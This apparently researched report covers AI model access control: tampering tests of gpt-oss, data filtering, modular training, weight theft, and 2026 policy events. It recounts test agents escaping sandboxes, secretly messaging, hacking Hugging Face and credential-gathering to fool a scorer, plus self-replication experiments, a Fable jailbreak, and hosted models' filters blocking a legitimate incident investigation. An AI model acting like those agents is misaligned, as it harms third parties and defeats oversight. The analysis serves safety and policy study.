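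The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in experimental procedures and the stages of creating a biological threat. For one test, experts with doctorates wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. The hacking tests used competition puzzles and five small practice networks. Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, and in biology also with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

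| Field | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 |
| Hacking, competition puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
| Hacking, practice networks | Neither succeeded without hints | No comparison |

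OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified versions did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. This finding and the small advantage over other open models contributed to the decision to publish.

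For August 2025, the comparison was probably fair to gpt-oss or even harsh on it. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it likely underestimated them and overestimated what its own release added. Its worst-case estimate was less reliable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might get more out of the model.

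The result is much weaker evidence about models released since, because the open models of late 2026 are much stronger and even a dangerous model could have only a small lead over them. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level if progress continued.

In hacking tests, gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Developers have been working on these general faults because they also annoy ordinary customers. Kimi K3 completed one full run on AISI's practice network, which differs from the one used to test gpt-oss, so such faults no longer keep every open model from finishing a long attack.

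Few developers have published tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only OpenAI reported tests of a model that its staff had modified for harm. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously test their models with the safeguards removed. Some may do so privately. DeepSeek's new promise to test without its server-side filters is an improvement, but the model it tests can still refuse requests and has had no extra training in dangerous subjects.

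### Why OpenAI's own filtering seemed to do little

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology by reusing an earlier model's filters for hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology collections. To see whether the halving had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general abilities and no such reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology.

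This result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments tested different changes to the training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their chosen topics, while half of a large biology collection may still contain most of the important facts, since textbooks and papers repeat one another. The comparison with o4-mini therefore suggests that halving the biology text is not enough, but it doesn't show how well a thorough filter would work in a model of that size. Wallace and colleagues also see some hope in the result, since an attacker might gain little by adding some biology text back if twice as much of it made so little difference.

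Outsiders cannot easily judge companies' filtering because companies rarely disclose how much data they removed. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies could certainly afford such filtering (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Biderman thinks they keep their training data secret to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. If developers had to give auditors these figures, regulators could judge a filter without the data being made public.

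### One model with removable parts

A company that filters virology out of its training data cannot sell a vaccine laboratory a model that knows virology unless it trains a second one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both models from one training run. The research firm AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM, with Anthropic.

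GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time (about half in the main experiment). Most of what is specific to virology therefore collects in the module. The developer can later leave the module in for trusted customers or delete it. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

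Roland and colleagues scored each version by how well it predicts text. A score of 0.6 in a subject means the version predicts text in that subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. They first tested the method on children's stories sorted by topic. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models 0.65. These last two scores stay well above zero because general knowledge of language helps with any story.

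Roland and colleagues then trained larger models on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering. When half of the training documents had no labels saying what they were about, deletion worked considerably better than filtering. The average score on the subjects to be removed was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model learns from it. Roland and colleagues think that once the virology module has specialised, it also absorbs much of the content of the unlabelled virology papers. This could be an advantage, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

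A developer could keep the complete model on its servers and openly release a copy without the sensitive modules. A licence could specify which modules the developer must delete. This would protect only the released copy, because anyone who stole the complete model would get every module.

The method is still far from practical use. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used some 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant would mix the separated knowledge back in. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that none of its production models use GRAM and that it is unsure whether any ever will. In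 its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic called modular training promising but wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models to show whether such methods reduce the danger.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

Dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts, such as how a certain virus changes as it spreads between animals. These facts appear in a small share of all documents, and a model can write letters, translate or program without them. A developer can therefore remove them from the training data with little effect on most customers.

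Even in biology, knowledge that helps people make vaccines overlaps with knowledge that helps them make weapons, so a broad filter also removes material useful to medical researchers. Narrower filters may not work, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that removing only a niche scientific topic does not produce a lasting safeguard. A model might also infer some of the missing facts from related material that the filter let through. Larger models may be better at this, which is one reason that results from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer may not apply to them.

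Hacking relies much more on abilities that customers want. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the code goes wrong. A long attack also takes planning, persistent use of tools and recovery from mistakes, as does any long programming task. Removing books about hacking from the training data would leave these abilities in place. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

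The gpt-oss tests offer some indirect evidence. Wallace and colleagues trained the model further on 264 hacking puzzles, and its scores on harder ones barely changed. If specialist training adds so little to a model's general abilities, leaving it out may not reduce them much. This inference is tentative, because a stronger model might benefit more from such training.

GRAM's cybersecurity result does not settle the question either. Its cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model could predict similar papers. A model might do badly at this and still be good at finding software flaws, because the shared weights were trained on a large collection of ordinary code.

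Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro may also be easier to undo than a filter on biology, because anyone restoring the missing skills starts with a model that programs well. They can generate practice material by letting the model attack test systems on their own computers, and see within minutes whether an attack worked. In biology, checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory. A developer that wants to be sure of keeping advanced hacking from criminals may therefore have to withhold a model because it is very good at programming, even though many customers want it for that skill.

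## Weights and models that leave without permission

A company that withholds a model must also protect its weights from theft. Unlike publication, theft usually creates one new holder instead of millions, and that holder may guard the copy as closely as the company guarded the original. Some control over who has the model can therefore survive a theft, though the company may not know that anyone has taken a copy.

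### What a thief gains by keeping quiet

When the US government issued its short-lived export rule for closed weights, it warned that stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", as Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports. That is true of any file, but many thieves would have good reasons not to share stolen weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick survey of motives, Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model because revealing the theft would damage its diplomatic relations. Selling public access would probably be unprofitable, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. A state gains most from a model that nobody outside the developer has, especially if it speeds up AI research, and publishing the model would end that advantage.

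The thief also gets less than the developer has. Weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the company trained it, so the thief doesn't learn from them how to build the next one. If open-weight models follow the best hosted ones by four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking, stealing a model already on sale gives an advantage of months at most. Stealing an unreleased model gives a longer lead and is harder to defend against, because outsiders have had no chance to learn what the model can do.

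Other governments have some influence over a single state that holds a stolen model. They can threaten sanctions, negotiate over how the state uses the model, or restrict the chips needed to run it on a large scale. None of this would work against millions of anonymous downloaders. The influence also weakens if the thief sells copies. Banerjee thinks each copy could sell for over $100 million, though perhaps for much less while good open models are free. Every buyer would also have to protect its copy from theft.

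Activists might steal a model to publish it. Banerjee considers this very unlikely and worries more about states, which are more capable and more dangerous. But an activist could be worse for access rules, because posting the model online gives it to everyone, while a state that hides its copy leaves most of the world without it.

A developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service. This could expose a thief who sells access or publishes the weights, but not an intelligence agency that runs the model on its own machines. In distillation, a company trains a model on another model's answers without getting its weights, though news reports often call this theft too.

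### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes about 38 distinct ways to attack a company that holds weights and cites hundreds of real cases in which attackers used them successfully. A company usually has to defend against all of them, because one weakness can be enough. If a company stops each kind of attack 99% of the time and the outcomes are independent, someone who tries all 38 still has about a 32% chance of getting in.

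About a dozen of the 38 are probably beyond criminals and other private groups but feasible for states. Nevo and colleagues therefore define five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
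| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

"Securing AI Model Weights" offers its five security levels as a planning aid, not a formal standard, and does not claim that every model needs the fifth. Its urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outside experts to try to steal them. Leading companies could do most of this within about a year, but had not fully done so by 2024.

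Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet protect a model from the most capable states if the model interacts with the internet. The necessary security might take around five years to develop. This is a serious problem for hosted models, because companies sell access to them over the internet. One proposed defence is to physically limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. But researchers found in January 2026 that weights can be compressed enough to make them easier to remove, so such limits would have to be tighter than the uncompressed file size suggests.

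Companies' security targets give a rough idea of their progress on security. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated criminals and corporate spies, but not states that single out the company for novel attacks. That resembles RAND's third level. A target does not show that the defences work. A breach at OpenAI in July 2026 provides more direct evidence about one company's defences.

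### The LLaMA leak and the record since

According to Nevo and colleagues, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The best-known leak was of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta announced it on February 24, 2023, and let researchers apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. On March 3 someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

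Meta sent takedown requests, including to the code-sharing site GitHub, but these could not remove the copies people had already made. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer released software that ran the smaller versions on ordinary laptops.

Stanford researchers soon fine-tuned the smallest version of the model into an assistant called Alpaca for less than $600. Another academic team built an assistant called Vicuna and, to try to comply with Meta's licence, published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. But anyone with the leaked file could add the differences back and obtain the whole model.

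The LLaMA leak probably did little lasting harm, because the model was weak by the standards of 2026 and Meta let the public download its successor in July 2023. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an older Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required an outsider to break into the developer's network, which supports RAND's advice to let fewer people access the weights.

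The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights through break-ins up to December 2025. Events in 2026 showed that companies might easily miss one.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an *agent* (a copy of the model that can use a computer) must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. There were 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and some of them may be impossible.

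The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that OpenAI had cut off from the internet and from one another. They could still reach an internal store of software packages, which they used to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. Agents also reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the same store. Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

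OpenAI (2026) at first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI's version did not check for this, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

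Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, according to OpenAI's technical report. They gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied private data and posted some of it in public datasets.

Commands, messages and attack files made up most of what left OpenAI's test environment. The models ran on OpenAI's servers throughout the known attack. An OpenAI secret also got out, a digital key that let its holder forge administrator credentials for the package store.

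### Warnings that OpenAI missed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security software, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine ones, linked several signals. The company disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose models were behind it. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later said the attackers' sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI developer (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

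The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The company learned of its own role only on July 20, about a week after the breach, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out. OpenAI lists several earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
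| Late May | A team saw an agent use the messages and the forbidden internet access | Leaders of the later security response did not grasp the significance |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Staff on call let the test continue |
| July 5 | Investigators found that someone had taken over the package store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
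| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and widened its investigation |

OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI now monitors agents' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

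Anthropic found similar incidents when it reviewed its records. Its models had hacked real companies during tests, the earliest in April, and neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). In one case, a model took several hundred rows of data from a company that happened to share its name with the test's fictional target. These incidents show that an AI developer and the company its model hacks can both miss a successful intrusion for months, although no weights were stolen.

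### Whether any weights left

The public evidence neither shows nor rules out that a person or an AI copied OpenAI's weights out of its network during the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that between July 13 and 19 the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover those days or the extent of the security breach.

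Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that the agents could have set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI or even sent out their weights. Patel doubts that they did, because the consequences would already be obvious, but a copy might wait or do nothing conspicuous. A better reason for doubt is that stealing weights would not have helped the agents much in fooling a test scorer. This reason has limits too, because OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Administrator access to the cluster that ran the agents' virtual machines may not have included access to stored weights.

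OpenAI could still act on the copies it held, though the steps it took would not have affected a copy on someone else's computer. By July 23 it had shut down work involving this family of research models and locked down the weights, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model. It moved copies into restricted storage, removed them from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys.

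### Why the investigators used an open-weight model

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the record was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this let the company finish in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the record also never had to leave the company's systems.

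Open release therefore helped a defender during a real attack, although GLM-5.2 is also useful to criminals because it assists with hacking. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

A host can also solve part of this problem by relaxing its filters for defenders whose identity it has checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. This works only if defenders join before an emergency, and they may still have to send sensitive data to an outside company.

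### Systems that copy themselves

An AI system *self-exfiltrates* when it copies its own weights, without permission, to a machine outside its developer's control. If the copy runs there, shutting down the original does not stop it. In the July attack, as far as anyone has shown, the agents controlled distant machines while their models stayed at OpenAI, so OpenAI could end the activity by stopping the models.

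To copy itself, a model needs access to its weights, a way to move a very large file unnoticed, and enough computing power at the destination. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of this by having models break into vulnerable machines and start a working copy of a model there. Two open-weight Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights, the smaller in 33% of attempts and the larger in 6% to 19%.

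Hosted models cannot reach their own weights, so the researchers had them try to copy Qwen's instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among older models, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% and GPT-5 in none. A successful copy could then attack another machine and make more copies.

These figures measure whether models can copy themselves when told to, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes, not how likely a model is to escape from its developer. The researchers had also deliberately placed weaknesses in the target machines. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no case in which anyone had got a language model to copy itself outside a laboratory. The planted weaknesses are less reassuring after the agents' attack on Hugging Face two months later, because those agents found unknown flaws in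 real systems. But that attack did not test whether the agents could also move and run a leading model's weights.

Hardware is another obstacle. The smaller Qwen model could run on a single data-centre chip, while Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 18. Far fewer machines could therefore run a copy of a very large model, and its use of so many chips would be easier to notice.

If a model is already public, self-copying releases nothing new, but the copies could keep spreading without a person to operate them. Arresting the person who started the first copy would then not stop the rest. If a closed model exfiltrated itself, the developer would lose exclusive possession of the weights, just as it would if a person stole them. But there might be no thief to prosecute or negotiate with, and the copy might not keep the weights secret, as a state that stole them would have reason to do.

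A system could also escape supervision by running a hidden copy of itself on the developer's own machines, where it would not have to move its weights out or find chips. According to Platformer, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote after the incident that leading agents would probably be capable of this within six months. The developer could still switch off such a copy, but would have to find it first. OpenAI took until July 29 to find and shut down one more little-used version from the research model's family, six days after reporting that all work with that family had stopped.

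## Summer 2026: one model withdrawn, another released for good

A government can shut down a hosted model by ordering the company that runs it to switch it off. The US Commerce Department did this to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Six weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, and nobody can now recall the copies. British and American government institutes had reported on the model's hacking capabilities days before the release.

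### An order that took effect overnight

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved it.

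Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12 that it would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model in the United States or abroad. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

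The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available. The shutdown was quick because no customer had a copy of the weights. Users kept only the answers they had received over the previous three days.

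### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment, about particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was new.

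The letter gives two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This regulation fits the order poorly, because the order also applied to people with no link to military intelligence, such as a nurse in Canada.

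A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad sends a request and gets an answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers what the government might be controlling. Weights fit the law best because they are technology in the ordinary sense, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would affect only the company's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

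The government could instead argue that it is controlling dangerous answers, since instructions for a cyberattack may be information needed to make or use a controlled tool. That argument would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate such answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

If the government is controlling access alone, that conflicts with its own earlier guidance. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export law, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

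BIS could answer that access amounts to a transfer because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this by comparing a hosted model with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving compiled software to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export, even though the recipient can sometimes reconstruct the source code with great effort. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is as cheap and effective as Anthropic maintains, so the company's warnings about Chinese copying would have helped the government's case.

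On June 23 Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. The department's legal power to issue it was doubtful, but the model went offline worldwide because Anthropic obeyed. Even this power would have been of little use against published weights, since the export rules exempt published technology.

### The terms of the models' return

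The government and Anthropic also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said it amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or take Fable down. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

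When Anthropic later tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. All of the models it tried could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If that is right, the jailbreak added very little risk. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said the letter had not needed a review by other departments.

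The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable stayed barred, and he could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

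By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases future ones. The department kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Because the model was still on Anthropic's servers, the government could negotiate over fixes, later models and whether people could use this one.

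Ten days before the letter, the president had signed the executive order behind the government's voluntary review, and the order ruled out mandatory licensing for advanced models. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers now understand BIS can restrict a model's distribution if they bypass the voluntary review. This supports MacCarthy's view that the review is voluntary in name only. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

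### Eleven days between launch and publication

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 as a hosted model and said it would publish the weights on July 27. Demand exceeded the company's computing capacity, and within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies with spare machines serve the customers Moonshot could not.

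The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 and published their results on July 23. They found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, but concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack. Moonshot published the weights four days later, as promised, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

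Neither institute is a regulator, and their assessment set no conditions for the release. The American government's voluntary review would not have helped. Officials completed its framework only around the start of August, and the text states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The review depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." The European Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, six days after the weights came out.

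In the days before the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Moonshot could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access to the company's products without a licence (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot released the model anyway, but this is weak evidence about whether such threats can work. American officials were complaining about distillation, and in the same week the administration defended open-weight models in general, so Moonshot had no clear reason to think that keeping the weights private would spare it.

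Officials had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That requirement would affect hosting companies in the United States, but not copies on private machines or servers abroad. Until July 27, only Moonshot and the Chinese government could have kept the weights from the public. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on open-weight models at the time, but it allowed this release.

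The June shutdown further weakens the American accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Fable was public for three days in June and the first half of July, so Moonshot had only about 18 days of ordinary access in the five weeks between the two models' launches. Dean Ball, a senior strategist at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

### Hosting and jurisdiction

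Fable and Kimi K3 differed in both how they were released and whether American law could reach their developers, so the two cases do not show that governments can control hosted models but not open ones. Fable was hosted, and its developer was within reach of American law. Kimi K3 was also hosted for its first eleven days, but even then Washington could not have ordered Moonshot to switch it off.

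| Model and period | Who could end all use of it |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, hosted in the United States | Anthropic, or the US government by an order to Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 from July 16 to July 26, hosted by Moonshot | Moonshot, or the Chinese government by an order to Moonshot |
| Kimi K3 from July 27, published | Nobody |

A government can withdraw a model if the model is available only through a host that is subject to the government's laws. Once the weights are published, no government can withdraw the model, including the one in the developer's own country. That summer, no American company was about to publish a powerful model's weights against its government's wishes, so the effect of publication can't be separated from that of the developer's nationality.

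These events also don't show how much the June order improved safety. The government switched off two models for most of three weeks, but there is no public evidence that this prevented an attack. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used several other models for the same purpose. The order may also have depended on circumstances that will not recur. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, and it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rivals' models with comparable hacking capabilities.

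Kimi K3 was not a severe test either, because the evaluators found it much weaker than the best American models. If they had found that it could help an amateur cause a pandemic, the American government might have pressed Beijing hard to stop the release, but eleven days would have been little time to persuade it.

### Whether shutdowns drive customers to open weights

A customer who loses a service overnight has a reason to prefer a model that no government can switch off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the June order taught foreign governments and companies to see dependence on American AI as a risk. The most available alternatives are Chinese open-weight models. If this argument is right, each order withdrawing a model reduces the number of users the next order can affect.

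Sellers thought the argument would appeal to customers. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having advanced capability "without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Neither example shows how many customers switched.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But the growth began long before the order, and the models are also much cheaper. Figures for the weeks just before and after June 12 would be better evidence.

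Their most striking example is GLM-5.2. They write that Z.ai released it under a permissive licence the day after the order, and that this was no coincidence. Accounts of the date differ because the release came in two stages. Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service access to a hosted version on June 13 and published the weights on June 16, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). NVIDIA's model description for developers, *GLM-5.2* (2026), gives the same date for the weights.

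There is no good reason to think that the order caused the release of GLM-5.2, though it may have made the model more attractive. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 a.m. Beijing time on June 13. Z.ai could not have built a 753-billion-parameter model that day, and Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* (2026), written on June 13, already reported that the weights would follow the next week. The order might have led Z.ai to launch a few hours earlier or to add its promise of "technical access without borders", but Graylin and Rosenwasser give no evidence of either.

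### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 revived proposals in Washington to ban Chinese open models, and American technology companies organised against a ban. Microsoft led the drafting of an open letter dated July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Nvidia, Amazon and Meta signed, as did Google and OpenAI after first staying out, but Anthropic did not.

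The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise their response. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If society relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few companies gain control of an essential technology. The signatories want the government to expand access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

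Events in June gave some support to the argument about single points of failure. By then, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). When the government acted on a weakness in Fable's safeguards, Anthropic also had to switch off Mythos, and Anthropic's defensive partners lost access to it for at least two weeks. A defender with its own copy of a model could have kept working, though with a less capable model.

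Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27, the day Moonshot published the weights, that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would shield companies like Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be such businesses.

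Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. The danger is the same whether or not it publishes those models, and the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. Anthropic therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. It also wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to guard against misuse by criminals and terrorists.

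The two texts agree on more than the public quarrel suggested:

| Issue | Industry letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Beyond the developer's control | Impossible to withdraw |
| A general ban on open weights | Opposed | Opposed |
| Benefits of open weights | Wider access, more competition, control for customers | Largely agrees |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted rules against unlawful copying | A crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
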